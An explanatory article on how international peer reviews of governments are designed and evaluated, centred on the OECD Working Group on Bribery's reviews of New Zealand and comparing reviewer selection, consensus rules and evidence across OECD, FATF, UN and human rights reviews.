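# Design features that make international peer review effective

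## How international peer review works and how its effects are measured

In international peer review, governments examine how well one of them meets a standard they have all accepted. Officials from a few countries, usually with help from the secretariat (the permanent staff of the international organisation that hosts the review), question the government under review, write a report on its laws and practice, and recommend changes. The government has no legal duty to make the recommended changes. States use peer review for corruption, money laundering, tax, trade and human rights, among other fields. It is only loosely related to the peer review of scientific papers, since it examines a state's conduct and the reviewers work for other states.

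Nobody can compel the reviewed state to act, so any effect must come from how the members set up the review and from what the state's politicians, officials and voters do with the result.

### A review of New Zealand

In 2001, New Zealand joined the Anti-Bribery Convention of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. The treaty obliges governments to make it a crime for their citizens and companies to bribe foreign officials. A committee of the member states, the Working Group on Bribery, reviews how each of them enforces it. The group examined New Zealand in 2002 and 2006, and later began a third review. For that review, the government answered a questionnaire and provided its legislation.

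According to the OECD's *New Zealand Phase 3 Monitoring Report* (2013), the review team had two officials from Israel, two from Korea and two members of the OECD secretariat. One of the Koreans was a prosecutor, and one of the Israelis was a legal adviser to the tax administration. They spent three days in Auckland and Wellington in April 2013, meeting officials, business people, civil society groups and journalists. Several people they met, including a senior official of the financial intelligence unit, said bribery was not part of New Zealand's culture. On the last day, the Serious Fraud Office, which investigates foreign bribery, told the team that it had just received a complaint about a New Zealander paying bribes in Africa.

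The examiners found that New Zealand had not prosecuted anyone for foreign bribery in twelve years. Four allegations had surfaced, and the Serious Fraud Office opened its first two investigations in July 2013, three months after the visit. The law also exempted bribes paid in countries that did not treat them as a crime (the "dual criminality" exception). A company was liable only if one of its most senior people had criminal intent, so a large firm could escape liability when a middle manager paid the bribe. The Working Group had criticised both rules in 2006.

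The plenary, the meeting of all member states, adopted the report on 10 October 2013 under a rule known as consensus minus one, which let New Zealand comment on the draft and have its views recorded but not block the text. The following week, the justice minister, Judith Collins, welcomed the review in a statement, *Bill supports zero-tolerance for organised crime* (Collins, 2013). She pointed out that the review dealt with a single offence and that New Zealand consistently came first in Transparency International's ranking of countries by perceived corruption. The OECD (2013) asked for a written report on company liability within six months, with further reports every six months if needed, and a report on all the recommendations within two years.

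In November 2015 New Zealand's Parliament removed the dual criminality exception and made a company liable for a bribe that an employee pays on its behalf, unless the company took reasonable steps to prevent it. In March 2016 the Working Group concluded that New Zealand had fully implemented 21 of the 29 recommendations, partly implemented seven and not implemented one (OECD, *New Zealand*, 2016). By then the Serious Fraud Office had opened six investigations, none of which had led to a prosecution.

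The next review team, from Ireland and Israel, visited New Zealand in May 2024 and again consulted judges, journalists and civil society, according to Transparency International New Zealand's *OECD Report highlights that more is needed*. The Working Group adopted the report that December. The OECD's *New Zealand must strengthen foreign bribery detection and its corporate liability framework* (2024) says the country has improved its laws but has still never prosecuted a foreign bribery case. New Zealand is due to report back in December 2026.

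### Definition and stages

The usual definition comes from Fabrizio Pagani's 2002 OECD paper, *Peer Review*, which built a model of the practice from the organisation's own procedures. Pagani defines peer review as a "systematic examination and assessment" of how one state performs, which other states carry out to help it improve its policies and keep to agreed standards. Carraro and Jongen (2020), in *Peer Review in Financial Integrity Matters*, a background paper for a United Nations panel, list the four elements that Pagani requires: a basis for the proceedings, such as a treaty clause or a decision of an international organisation; a standard to measure the state against; designated actors to carry out the review; and a procedure for them to follow. In New Zealand's case, the convention supplied the basis and, with the Working Group's later recommendations, the standard. Israel, Korea,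 the secretariat and the plenary were the actors, and the Working Group's rules for the third phase of its monitoring set the procedure.

None of these elements includes a power to enforce. A review team gives advice, whereas an international court issues a judgment that binds the state. An inspector with legal powers, such as a bank supervisor, can demand documents and punish a refusal, but the OECD (2024) tells its examiners that a country need not disclose anything its own laws protect. Committees of independent experts, such as those that monitor the UN human rights treaties, also lack the power to compel, but their members serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. This difference affects the kind of pressure a review can bring, because in a peer review the reviewed state faces representatives of states that trade with it, ask it for evidence in criminal cases, and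 will be reviewed themselves.

Carraro and Jongen divide the procedure into five stages, and reviews differ at every one of them.

The first is information gathering. The reviewed state normally fills in a questionnaire about itself, and the secretariat, other members or outside groups may add to it. Many review teams also visit the country. The questionnaire has some value even before reviewers read it, because the government has to examine its own laws and practice to answer.

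The next stage is evaluation. In the reviews under the UN Convention against Corruption ("UN corruption reviews" from here on), experts from two states carry out the evaluation with the secretariat's support. In the Universal Periodic Review (UPR), through which the UN Human Rights Council examines every member state's human rights record, any state may make recommendations. OECD bribery reviews combine the two approaches. A small team writes a draft, which the whole membership then debates.

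At the adoption stage, peer reviews differ mainly in how much control the reviewed state has over the final text. Under consensus minus one, that state is heard but cannot veto the text. In the UN corruption reviews, it takes part in the dialogue that settles the wording.

Some review bodies automatically publish the full report, while others publish only a summary and let the government decide whether to release the rest. Some bodies also rate countries, but the rules of the UN corruption reviews forbid ranking them.

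The fifth and last stage is follow-up, which consists of scheduled checks on whether the state has carried out the recommendations. New Zealand's progress reports belong to this stage. Any recommendations still outstanding become part of the first stage of the state's review in the next cycle, the period in which every member is reviewed.

Most of the evidence on how these choices work comes from the reviews in the table. Most of the membership figures are Carraro and Jongen's, from 2020. The OECD bribery figure is from 2024, and the UPR covers every UN member.

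| Review | Host | Subject | Members | First reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD bribery reviews | OECD | Bribery of foreign officials | 46 | 1999 |
| UN corruption reviews | United Nations | Corruption | 187 | 2010 |
| MESICIC | Organization of American States | Corruption | 33 | 2002 |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and its regional bodies | FATF, with nine regional bodies | Money laundering and terrorist financing | More than 200 | Early 1990s |
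| Global Forum | OECD | Exchange of tax information | 160 | 2010 |
| Universal Periodic Review (UPR) | UN Human Rights Council | Human rights | 193 | 2008 |

The International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Civil Aviation Organization run safety reviews that share some of these features.

### How a review might change a state

A review can affect a government by producing information, putting it under pressure, or teaching its officials. There is some evidence of all three in New Zealand's case.

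Information matters to other governments because complying with the standard often puts a country at a disadvantage. Exporters from a country that prosecutes bribery may lose contracts to firms from countries that ignore it, so that country has reason to want proof that the others are prosecuting too. The OECD therefore lists a level playing field among the purposes of its monitoring. Reviews can also give the reviewed state new information. The NZ Herald quoted the Working Group's finding that New Zealand's authorities had missed a number of allegations in the foreign press and learned of them only from the Working Group.

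Other governments exert peer pressure, mostly in the plenary and through requests for further reports. Public pressure comes from the state's own citizens, press and markets once they have read the findings. New Zealand offers unusually direct evidence of pressure because the government had to explain where its bill came from. The Ministry of Justice's *Organised Crime and Anti-corruption Legislation Bill* (2014), a disclosure statement written for Parliament, concedes that the OECD's criticism of the company liability rule "has some merit". It explains that the ministry added a clause to "respond to this criticism and prevent future criticism". The wording suggests that officials expected the examiners to return. There was less basis for public pressure, because the people harmed by foreign bribery mostly live abroad and a minister can answer a critical report by pointing to the country's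 first place in a ranking of the least corrupt countries.

Learning is harder to observe. The ministry noted that its new clause was unlike anything else in New Zealand's Crimes Act but close to the approach of Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. Officials may have learned of this approach through the review or by reading the foreign statutes. Carraro and Jongen report that reviewers also learn, as government experts who have examined another country take that knowledge back to their own ministries.

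The most important route probably depends on why a state falls short. Advice can help a government that does not know how to investigate a bribe paid overseas, but only pressure is likely to move one that does not want to investigate its biggest exporter. The routes can also interfere with each other, because delegates talk less freely about their failures when the public is listening. *Peer reviews* (2023), a chapter on the OECD's practice, distinguishes collective learning from the "more robust techniques" of pressure. It adds that critics who find little change in policy may be overlooking important indirect effects. The warning is fair, but an indirect effect that no one can trace is not evidence for a design either.

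### Implementation, compliance and effectiveness

If a regional manager of a New Zealand engineering firm had bribed a foreign official to win a contract before 2015, the firm itself would probably have escaped liability, because a regional manager is too junior to count as its directing mind. Parliament then made companies liable for what such employees do. This was implementation, meaning that the state adopted the rule that the standard requires. Compliance would mean enforcing that rule, with the Serious Fraud Office investigating the payment, obtaining bank records from the other country and prosecuting the firm. Effectiveness would mean that firms of this kind pay fewer bribes, which is the convention's purpose.

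Laws, enforcement and the amount of bribery can each change without the others, and each is harder to measure than the last. Statutes are public, and investigations and prosecutions can be counted where governments disclose them. Bribes are secret, so a lack of court cases could mean either that exporters are honest or that the police are not looking. The 2013 examiners leaned towards the second explanation, as did some New Zealand officials. A senior figure at the Serious Fraud Office had argued publicly that New Zealanders must be paying bribes, because they did business in the same places where the authorities had caught American and British companies doing so. The Ministry of Justice told Parliament that it did not expect the new liability clause to increase court cases significantly. A law with no visible effect on prosecutions might still deter bribery if companies tighten their controls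 in response, but nobody has measured whether New Zealand companies did.

The same gap between law and enforcement exists across the convention's member states. By 2018, all 44 states that were then members had made foreign bribery a crime, but a Transparency International assessment from that year, cited by Carraro and Jongen, found active enforcement in seven of them and little or none in 22.

Scholars call the extreme version of this gap mock compliance, in which a state adopts the required rules on paper but doesn't change its conduct. New Zealand is a borderline case. RNZ (2024) quoted an admission that the country had changed its law in response to the 2013 review, but had not necessarily changed how it applied that law. However, the Serious Fraud Office went from no investigations to six in under three years, which is a change in conduct even if no trial followed. A review team that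 reads only statutes can't detect mock compliance, because it will give full marks to a state that never applies them.

Terminology varies, which causes some confusion when comparing reviews. For instance, the FATF's ratings of "technical compliance" mostly concern what scholars would call implementation. Carraro and Jongen point out that a review may secure perfect compliance with a standard and still achieve almost nothing if the standard itself does little against the problem.

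### Three kinds of evidence

Most of what researchers know about the design of peer reviews comes from asking the people who take part. Carraro and Jongen draw on a project that ran from 2013 to 2017, in which researchers surveyed and interviewed government officials, secretariat staff and civil society groups, and sat in on plenary sessions. This kind of evidence is good for learning whether delegates trust the examiners, whether they feel pressure, and which sort of recommendation they find usable. These perceptions matter because a government can more easily dismiss a report that its own officials consider unfair. But delegates know much less about what happens in ministries that never send anyone to the meetings, and they have some stake in believing that their work is useful, so their reports that a feature makes a review more effective show only that they think it does.

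An implementation record counts recommendations carried out or ratings improved, with no comparison group. New Zealand's 21 out of 29 is an example. Such records have the advantage of covering what a government has done, and in New Zealand's case the plenary decided what counted. In the UN corruption reviews, by contrast, 90 per cent of states reported legislative measures and reforms, but Carraro and Jongen caution that the states supplied this information themselves.

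Even a carefully kept record of implemented recommendations gives each one the same weight. New Zealand's rewriting of its rules on company liability counted as one, and so did giving its export credit agency written guidance on agents' commissions. The recommendation to step up detection, investigation and prosecution, arguably the purpose of the review, also counted as only one, and New Zealand met it only in part. The Ministry of Justice's *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials* could therefore correctly state in 2024 that New Zealand had implemented almost all the recommendations of its last review, at the same time as the Working Group was pointing out that the country had never prosecuted anyone for foreign bribery.

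A comparative estimate tries to work out what would have happened without the review. The researcher compares reviewed cases with unreviewed ones, or more closely reviewed cases with less closely reviewed ones, before and after. In the simplest form:

effect of the review = (change among the reviewed) − (change among the unreviewed)

Suppose, for illustration, that the share of firms paying bribes falls from 20 to 12 per cent among companies from reviewed states, and from 20 to 17 per cent among the rest. The share fell by eight points in the first group, but three of those points would presumably have come without the review, so the estimated effect of the review is five points. This estimate assumes that the share would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups. It is wrong if the states that signed up were already curbing bribery. It is also wrong if firms from other states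 start bribing more to win the contracts that reviewed firms have given up, because the gap then widens without any further improvement among reviewed firms.

Few studies estimate the effects of peer review by comparing countries that take part with countries that don't. One that does finds less bribery among foreign companies in Vietnam if they come from countries in the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention. One reason such studies are scarce is that successful reviews tend to expand until few countries are left for comparison. The Universal Periodic Review (UPR) covers every member of the United Nations, so researchers have to rely on differences in when states were reviewed or how strict the recommendations were.

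### Why causes are hard to isolate

The history of New Zealand's 2015 reform bill makes the reform harder to call a clear success for the review. The examiners recommended changes in October 2013, and Parliament made them two years later. That was a far better record than after the previous review, when New Zealand had fully implemented only three of 20 recommendations by December 2008.

Governments tend to carry out reforms they already had in mind, and examiners tend to recommend those same reforms. Collins had announced the bill earlier in 2013, before the Working Group adopted its report, and most of the bill's content came from an August 2011 strategy against organised crime. The repeal of the dual criminality exception had been in a draft bill since about 2008. The examiners knew this and urged New Zealand to proceed with its planned amendments.

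The company liability clause is the part of the bill that can most confidently be attributed to the review. When the review team visited in April 2013, the ministry planned to refer the matter to the Law Commission, an advisory body, which would have taken about two years before anything reached Parliament. By the time the examiners were finishing their report, the ministry had promised a quicker look at foreign bribery alone. The original Cabinet paper did not include the clause, and the ministry says it added the clause because of the OECD's criticism.

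The review may still deserve some credit for the rest, however. The Working Group had asked for the repeal of the dual criminality exception in 2006, before the government drafted it, so the repeal may have been a late result of the previous round, even though it looked in 2013 like a reform already planned. The Working Group had also made its demand on company liability in 2006, without success for seven years. The six-monthly reports may have brought about the change after 2013, or the government may have happened to have a suitable bill on its way to Parliament, to which it could easily add a clause.

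Several bodies also review the same state at once. The same bill responded to a 2009 FATF evaluation of New Zealand's controls on money laundering and to criticism in the United States government's annual report on human trafficking, and it allowed New Zealand to ratify the UN Convention against Corruption. Each of those bodies could list the law among its achievements, so adding the lists together would count one act of Parliament several times.

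Scores are also a poor guide because stricter reviews produce lower scores. Carraro and Jongen warn against treating the reviews with the best compliance figures as the most effective, because some require only a law, while others also require evidence that the authorities use it. Strictness can also vary within a single review. In 2016 the Working Group marked its recommendation to New Zealand on company liability as fully implemented, but reserved the right to look again once it could see how the law worked in practice. In 2024 it found deficiencies in the new mechanism. A researcher who relied on the scores alone might conclude that New Zealand's compliance had worsened.

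The last difficulty, and the one most relevant to design, is that features come in bundles. OECD bribery reviews have expert examiners, visits, consensus minus one, full publication and close follow-up. The UN corruption reviews also use experts, but visits are optional, the reviewed state has a say over the text and over publication of the full report, no plenary discusses individual countries, and in 2020 there was still no formal follow-up. They also cover about four times as many states, many of them much poorer. If the first group of states enforces its laws better than the second, any of these differences could be the cause, or several of them together. To isolate the effect of one feature, one would want a review that changed only one rule, or a rule that applied to only some members. Where neither exists, the case for a feature has to rest on what participants report and on histories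 as detailed as that of New Zealand's company liability clause.

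## Who does the reviewing: diplomats, government experts or secretariat staff

The team that reviewed New Zealand in 2013 combined government experts with secretariat staff. In the UPR, New Zealand would face diplomats from any country that wanted to speak. In some of the OECD's tax reviews, the secretariat would write the report from questionnaires, without a visit. These reviewers differ in what they know about the subject, whom they answer to and what they risk by being blunt. Those differences probably matter, but most of the evidence suggests that the rules reviewers work under matter more than their profession.

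### Who examines and who drafts

The UPR comes closest to review by everybody. The reviewed state presents a report on itself to a working group of the 47 members of the Human Rights Council, and other governments then question it and make recommendations, without having to agree with one another. Carraro and Jongen note that diplomats normally do this, in coordination with their ministries at home. Three Council members, known as the troika, compile the recommendations in an outcome report (Cox 2019, *State Human Rights Performance and Recommendations under the Universal Periodic Review*) but reach no verdict of their own. The reviewed state says which recommendations it accepts.

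The two-country teams in OECD bribery reviews usually consist of prosecutors, judges or civil servants who deal with corruption at home, and the plenary can change their draft. The Council of Europe's Group of States against Corruption (GRECO) works in much the same way. In the UN corruption reviews, the examiners instead agree on the text with the reviewed government.

FATF sends larger teams and trains them first. A team usually has five or six assessors, including at least one specialist each in law, finance and law enforcement (FATF 2024). They spend about three weeks in the country and write a report of up to 100 pages, plus a technical annex. Each assessor leads on the topics they know best, but the whole team is responsible for the report. Secretariat staff organise the process and advise on how the plenary has interpreted the standard in the past. According to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*,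 a guide to the process, the assessors alone decide which text and ratings go to the plenary.

The OECD's tax reviews rely much more on staff. In the Global Forum, which checks whether governments exchange tax information, two expert assessors take part but the secretariat drafts the report. In the Inclusive Framework on Base Erosion and Profit Shifting, an agreement against tax avoidance by multinationals, the secretariat does the analysis. Other governments mostly answer questionnaires about the reviewed state and approve the result. For one of the agreement's four standards, the report is adopted after three weeks unless a member objects in writing. Relying on staff can work because many of the questions are narrow. An official in Paris can check on paper whether a treaty contains a required clause, but could not judge that way whether a country's prosecutors are trying hard enough.

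| Review | Who examines | Who drafts | Who settles the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPR | Any UN member, usually through diplomats | Three states compile the recommendations | Each state words its own recommendations |
| UN corruption reviews | Experts from two states | The examiners, with the secretariat | The examiners and the reviewed state together |
| OECD bribery reviews | Officials from two states | The examiners, with the secretariat | Plenary, by consensus minus one |
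| FATF | Five or six trained assessors | The assessors, with the secretariat | The assessors' draft stands unless the plenary agrees to change it |
| Global Forum | Two expert assessors | The secretariat | A group of members, in which no single state can block |

### How reviewers are assigned

If examiners go easy on their friends, governments have good reason to care who examines them. The UN corruption reviews choose examiners by lot, which prevents governments from picking friends and rivals from volunteering. Unless other rules narrow the draw, however, a lottery can select examiners who cannot read the country's laws.

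The FATF president appoints assessors from candidates that member countries nominate, and the assessed country has no say. Under FATF's *5th Round Procedures*, the selection should take into account factors including experience, training course results, the language of the evaluation and the type of legal system. Assessors must also disclose conflicts of interest.

The OECD's Development Assistance Committee, in which donor governments review one another's foreign aid, leaves more room for lobbying. Two members examine each donor, and the secretariat drafts the report. The secretariat also proposes the examiners, following guidelines on factors such as size and language, but the committee works by consensus and delegates can object. Iannantuoni, Dietrich and Reinsberg (2022), in *Who Reviews Whom, Where and Why?*, tested whether donors use this opportunity to get friendly examiners. For all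 516 reviews from 1962 to 2020, they compared the pair chosen with every other pair of members that could have served.

A pair of examiners was more likely to be chosen if one of them was about as large a donor as the reviewed country or shared its language. Similarity in party ideology or in beliefs about the role of markets made no reliable difference. Examiners that voted like the reviewed donor in the UN General Assembly had a weak tendency to be picked more often, but this disappeared after controlling for size and language. Together, these factors explain very little of who was chosen. The study is therefore stronger evidence against alliances influencing the choice than it is for the guidelines influencing it.

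Donors had more influence over where the examiners went. Reviews normally include a visit to at least one country that receives the donor's aid. The donor proposes the options, usually three for a single visit, and the review team chooses among them. Iannantuoni and colleagues studied the 116 reviews since 1996 with information on these visits and found some evidence that donors' strategic interests affected the destination. A government that can't choose its examiners may therefore benefit nearly as much from influencing where they go.

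### What consensus minus one changes

Suppose examiners want to write that a country's prosecutors dropped a bribery case to protect a large exporter. In a UN corruption review, the government can refuse to accept the sentence, and the examiners have to soften it or leave it out. In an OECD bribery review, the government can argue against the sentence in the plenary, but it stays in if the other 45 members agree.

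Those 45 members still have to agree, so a friendly government could in principle withhold its agreement to protect the reviewed state. FATF deals with this by letting the assessors' findings stand unless the members, excluding the assessed country, reach a consensus to overrule them. A friendly government would therefore have to persuade every other member before a criticism could be removed. A mistaken finding is equally hard to remove, so three reviewers, none from the assessors' own countries, comment on the draft before it reaches the plenary. They cannot change it, but the assessors have to answer their substantive comments.

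Jongen (2018), in *The authority of peer reviews among states in the global governance of corruption*, interviewed 45 delegates and secretariat staff from the OECD bribery reviews, GRECO and the UN corruption reviews. OECD and GRECO delegates generally liked that the consensus-minus-one rule stopped a state from watering down its own report, but some said it encouraged "backscratching". Once the plenary makes a recommendation to one country, it becomes a standard for the next, so delegates have an interest in sparing others the recommendations they would not want themselves. Several admitted to being lenient with neighbours or with countries whose legal systems resembled their own.

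The same self-interest can also make delegates stricter. Those whose own countries had already received an unwelcome recommendation were particularly keen to see that no other country escaped it. This depends on the plenary discussing every report, which does not happen in the UN corruption reviews. Delegates there told Jongen that they had little idea how other countries' reports were produced, and some assumed that governments could edit them freely. Even if governments rarely do so, the suspicion makes the reports easier to discount.

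Some African and Asia-Pacific delegates nevertheless preferred the UN procedure. They said that governments are more likely to carry out recommendations they have agreed to, and that stricter rules would have kept some states from joining. The argument is serious in a body with more than 180 members, but it is less convincing as a claim about results, because a government that can refuse recommendations will tend to accept the ones it finds easy.

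### Expertise and pressure

The usual argument for sending experts is that they know which questions to ask. Jongen expected reviews with many diplomats in the plenary to have less authority, meaning that participants would be less likely to regard them as legitimate. In the second half of 2015, she surveyed 558 officials involved in the same three reviews, and 272 responded. The table gives average scores on a scale from 1 to 4, where higher is better.

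| Perception | OECD bribery reviews | GRECO | UN corruption reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exerts peer pressure | 2.92 | 2.69 | 2.30 |
| Exerts public pressure | 2.61 | 2.61 | 2.10 |
| Is free of political bias | 2.44 | 2.97 | 2.60 |
| Gives an accurate picture of states' performance | 2.96 | 3.07 | 2.68 |
| Promotes learning | 2.94 | 2.97 | 2.91 |
| Respondent trusts the other delegates | 2.84 | 2.92 | 2.93 |

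GRECO scored highest on authority overall. The reviews differed most on peer pressure, where the review a respondent took part in accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in answers. The OECD bribery reviews scored highest on pressure and lowest on freedom from bias. Interviewees attributed the perceived bias partly to the United States, which sends large delegations, sits on the group's management committee and enforces the convention more actively than any other country. Some also credited American involvement with much of the pressure on lagging countries.

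Interviewees said that career diplomats in the UN plenary steered discussion towards procedure and lacked the background to question another country's record. One delegate dismissed the meetings as "just countries reading out statements".

It is hard to know how much of this is due to the diplomats. In all three reviews, experts examine the individual countries. The diplomats take part in the UN plenary, where even a prosecutor in their place would have had no country report to ask about. The lack of formal follow-up may also have kept the pressure low. Jongen sent the survey to diplomats as well as experts in the UN review, but only to experts and secretariat staff in the other two, so some of the difference in scores may come from who answered.

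In 2019, Carraro, Conzelmann and Jongen compared peer and public pressure in a wider set of five reviews, covering corruption, human rights, and trade and economic policy. They again combined a survey of participants with interviews. The best explanations for why some reviews exerted more pressure were institutional factors and whether participants accepted pressure as a proper part of the exercise. The expertise of the people involved did not explain the differences, nor did the policy area, the host organisation or participants' belief in peer review as an instrument.

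Five cases are too few to rule out expertise as a factor, and all of this evidence is based on perceptions. But the result fits what Jongen heard about the UN corruption reviews, where replacing the diplomats with prosecutors would not settle a disagreement over pressure. Several Western European delegates saw the reviews as a way of holding governments to their obligations, while several delegates from other regions thought that pressure had no place in them.

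Reviewers' expertise can still affect what a report contains. A diplomat can press a government hard on a recommendation, but it probably takes a lawyer to find a loophole like the one in New Zealand's old rule on company liability.

### Reviews by friends and rivals

Diplomats also represent their country's interests, and critics of the UPR focus on this. Terman and Voeten (2018) tested the criticism using more than 40,000 recommendations from the first two UPR cycles. They examined whether the severity of a recommendation and its acceptance by the reviewed state varied with how close the reviewing and reviewed states were. They measured closeness by similar voting in the UN General Assembly, military alliances, arms sales and aid.

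As Cox summarises the main results, states are more lenient with their strategic partners, but a reviewed state is more likely to accept a recommendation from a partner. The second effect was moderate. A state was about six percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation from a country whose UN voting was closer to its own by one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between countries). Terman and Voeten still found this effect when they compared recommendations on similar issues and of similar severity, and it was slightly stronger for the most demanding ones. The evidence for aid donors was weaker.

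The study's explanation is that a government can dismiss a rival's criticism as hostility, whereas a friend has no obvious motive for criticising except concern about the problem. The reviewed state then gives way to protect the relationship. Another possibility is that friendly governments clear their recommendations with each other in advance, in which case acceptance would show good coordination rather than influence. Either way, accepting a recommendation is only a promise, and the study did not examine what governments did afterwards.

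Friendly speakers might also crowd out serious criticism, as some governments have filled the speakers' list with supporters. Cox tested whether this distorts the overall result, using the whole first cycle and 126 reviews from the second. He counted only recommendations that called for action and compared them with an index of respect for civil and political rights. States with worse records generally received more of these recommendations, whatever their region and after allowing for their size. Together, the diplomats seem to identify the worse offenders, even though many go easy on their own partners.

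Any state may speak in the UPR, so a lenient ally of the country under review is only one of dozens of speakers, which dilutes favouritism. The same ally would make up half of a two-country team, where limiting favouritism depends on how reviewers are assigned and on whether the plenary is willing to correct them.

### A trial with food inspectors

Reviewers may reach different verdicts because of favouritism, but two honest experts may also disagree about the same thing. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, measured how often this happens among restaurant inspectors in and around Seattle. *Does Peer Review Work?* reports his trial, a rare comparative estimate of peer review based on random assignment.

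Beginning in 2014, Ho and the local health department randomly assigned half of the food safety inspectors to peer review. Ho writes that each of these inspectors spent one day a week for 16 weeks with a randomly selected colleague. They took turns leading the inspection, scored violations separately and then discussed their differences. The department used the results to train staff on the violations that caused the most confusion.

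*Government Under Review* (Ho and Elias, 2016) reports that inspectors who observed identical conditions disagreed nearly 60 per cent of the time. Peer review led inspectors to cite more violations. According to Stanford Lawyer, the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite any, so they became more consistent with one another.

The trial resembles international peer review because the inspectors reviewed each other as well as the restaurants. It changed how public officials enforced a rule, which is also the aim of an OECD bribery review. But these inspectors worked for the same department, applied the same health code and met every week. None of them had a government to defend or an exporter to protect. The trial therefore provides little evidence that a state will start prosecuting its companies because officials from two other countries told it to.

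If trained inspectors often disagree with their colleagues about a single kitchen, officials from different legal systems are unlikely to do much better when they judge a whole country's enforcement record. A state's rating may therefore depend partly on who is on the review team. Teams could easily copy the inspectors' method by having each member score the evidence alone before they confer.

### The case for peers and the case for staff

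The strongest argument for using government officials as reviewers is that they learn from the work. Delegates told Jongen that reviewing others, or being reviewed, had made them notice problems they had taken for granted at home. They also met counterparts they could later ask for evidence or an extradition. Secretariat officials may learn just as much, but they have no ministry to take it back to. Career diplomats are not much better placed because, according to one interviewee, they do not bring what they learn back to the capital for use in policy.

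The survey offers only limited support for this. All three reviews scored almost the same on learning, but they all use government experts as examiners, so the scores cannot show what would be lost by using secretariat staff instead. In the UN corruption reviews, learning scores also varied by region, averaging 3.20 among African delegates and 2.50 among Western Europeans. Many of the Europeans already took part in other reviews, so they may have had less left to learn or may have been judging the UN reviews against stricter ones.

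Supporters of using peers as reviewers also argue that officials who face the same problems at home give more realistic advice. This is plausible, but participants found the three reviews' recommendations about equally feasible.

The arguments for using secretariat staff are consistency and independence. A secretariat sees every country's review, while a visiting examiner may take part in only one. Staff can therefore point out, for example, that the plenary treated the same defect more strictly two years earlier. They also have no national legal system to defend and no upcoming review of their own. The aid reviews offer some support for the claim of independence. Delegates could object to the secretariat's choice of examiners, but the secretariat still seems to have kept alliances from influencing it.

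However, a secretariat works for the governments it reviews, and they approve its budget and procedures. A minister can also dismiss its criticism as the opinion of people who have never run an investigation, which is harder to do when the reviewer is a foreign prosecutor. None of these studies compares what governments did after staff reports with what they did after peer reports. It seems reasonable to have staff handle narrow questions about the text of laws and peers judge how well officials do their work, but this is an inference from how existing reviews operate.

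### What mixed teams leave unsolved

Most of these reviews combine government experts and secretariat staff. In the OECD bribery reviews and FATF, the experts make the judgements, which gives them more credibility with other governments, while staff contribute their knowledge of earlier cases. To keep staff from having too much influence, FATF excludes the secretariat officials who worked on a report, as far as possible, from selecting which of its issues the plenary will debate. FATF last amended these procedures (FATF 2022) in June 2026, and the current round of reviews is still in its early stages. The first two reports came out in December 2025, and FATF (2026) announced the adoption of reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore the following February.

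Adding secretariat staff to a team of peers does not give the team access to information the government wants to hide. An official told Jongen that when gathering information for the UN corruption reviews, "we are at the mercy of the state party under review". FATF puts the burden of proof on the country, so missing evidence counts against it. That rule probably does more to discourage governments from hiding information than any change in the team could.

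Mixed teams also leave members unequal. A government with a large delegation can prepare for every plenary discussion, while one with a single overworked official may read only the reports that concern it. Cox cites research by Cowan and Billaud that found Western countries can take part in the UPR more easily than developing ones, especially small island states with few resources.

Good examiners are also scarce, because the people best qualified to judge another country's prosecutors are usually busy with their own cases. FATF requires every member to contribute a minimum number of assessors and other reviewers over the current round. Members that have fallen short by June 2031 will have to pay for the missing staff time. The plenary may also suspend a member for serious or continuous failure to meet its basic commitments.

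## Examining conduct as well as laws

Even experienced prosecutors will learn little about a country's conduct if they only read its statutes. In Phase 1 of the Working Group on Bribery's reviews, examiners did little more than that. Governments answered a questionnaire about their laws, and examiners compared the answers with the convention. Denler (2022) notes in *The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention's Necessary Dual Commitments* that every member has passed this phase, whether or not it enforces its law. Later phases added checks on how police, prosecutors and courts apply the law.

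| Phase | First reviews | Main question | Site visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1999 | Does the law meet the convention's requirements? | None |
| 2 | Early 2000s | Do the authorities apply the law? | About a week |
| 3 | 2010 | Do they investigate and punish bribery, and have they fixed earlier weaknesses? | Three days |
| 4 | 2016 | The same, plus problems specific to the country | Two to four days |

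### Tools for checking practice

A site visit lets examiners question the people who handle cases, who may give a different account from the ministry that filled in the questionnaire. According to the OECD, the people questioned in Phase 2 included magistrates, police and tax officials. But a visit only works if they attend. A 2007 US diplomatic cable, published by the New Zealand news site Scoop, describes a visit to Ireland where participation was so poor that the examiners had little basis for judging the country's enforcement. Ireland agreed to a second visit.

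Examiners can use case files to answer questions that interviews leave open. The convention forbids governments to let national economic interest, relations with another state or the identity of the suspect influence a prosecution. To check for such influence, examiners have to learn why prosecutors dropped a particular case. They may get only a partial answer if the country's laws protect the file.

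Enforcement statistics are easier to obtain but harder to interpret. The convention does not specify how many prosecutions are enough, and a large exporter will normally have more bribery to prosecute than a small one. A count is more useful when examiners can compare it with the number of known allegations. *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (Jensen and Malesky, 2017) quotes the Phase 3 report on Australia, where the federal police had received 28 foreign bribery referrals and only one had led to prosecutions. What the count includes also matters. In its data up to the end of 2025, the OECD separates foreign bribery from related accounting and money laundering offences, so a country cannot appear active on bribery by punishing accounting offences.

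### Passing on law and failing on results

FATF gives separate ratings for laws and results. Assessors rate a country's technical compliance with each of 40 recommendations, from "compliant" to "non-compliant", mostly by examining its laws and rules. They also rate its effectiveness on 11 outcomes, from "high" to "low", by examining what its authorities have achieved. For example, one recommendation requires countries to make money laundering a crime, and a related outcome covers whether they investigate it, prosecute offenders and impose penalties that deter others. A country with a flawless statute but hardly any prosecutions can therefore be rated "compliant" on the recommendation and "low" on the outcome.

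FATF rates a country's laws separately from their effectiveness, so better drafting alone does not raise the effectiveness score. If FATF averaged the two ratings, a country with strong laws but poor results would get a middling grade, which its government could improve by amending a few more laws. Governments have reason to care about the effectiveness score because poor results can help put a country on FATF's public lists.

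The disadvantage is that rating effectiveness takes more judgement than checking a statute, which involves comparing two texts. Assessors have to decide how many prosecutions to expect given a country's size and risks, which leaves more room for the kind of disagreement that Ho found among food inspectors.

### Recommendations that reviewers can check

Reviewers also have to decide how precise their recommendations should be. In 2013 the Working Group told Russia to make it a crime to promise or offer a bribe to a foreign official, according to the anti-corruption site anticor.world. Anyone who can read the Russian criminal code can check whether Russia has done this.

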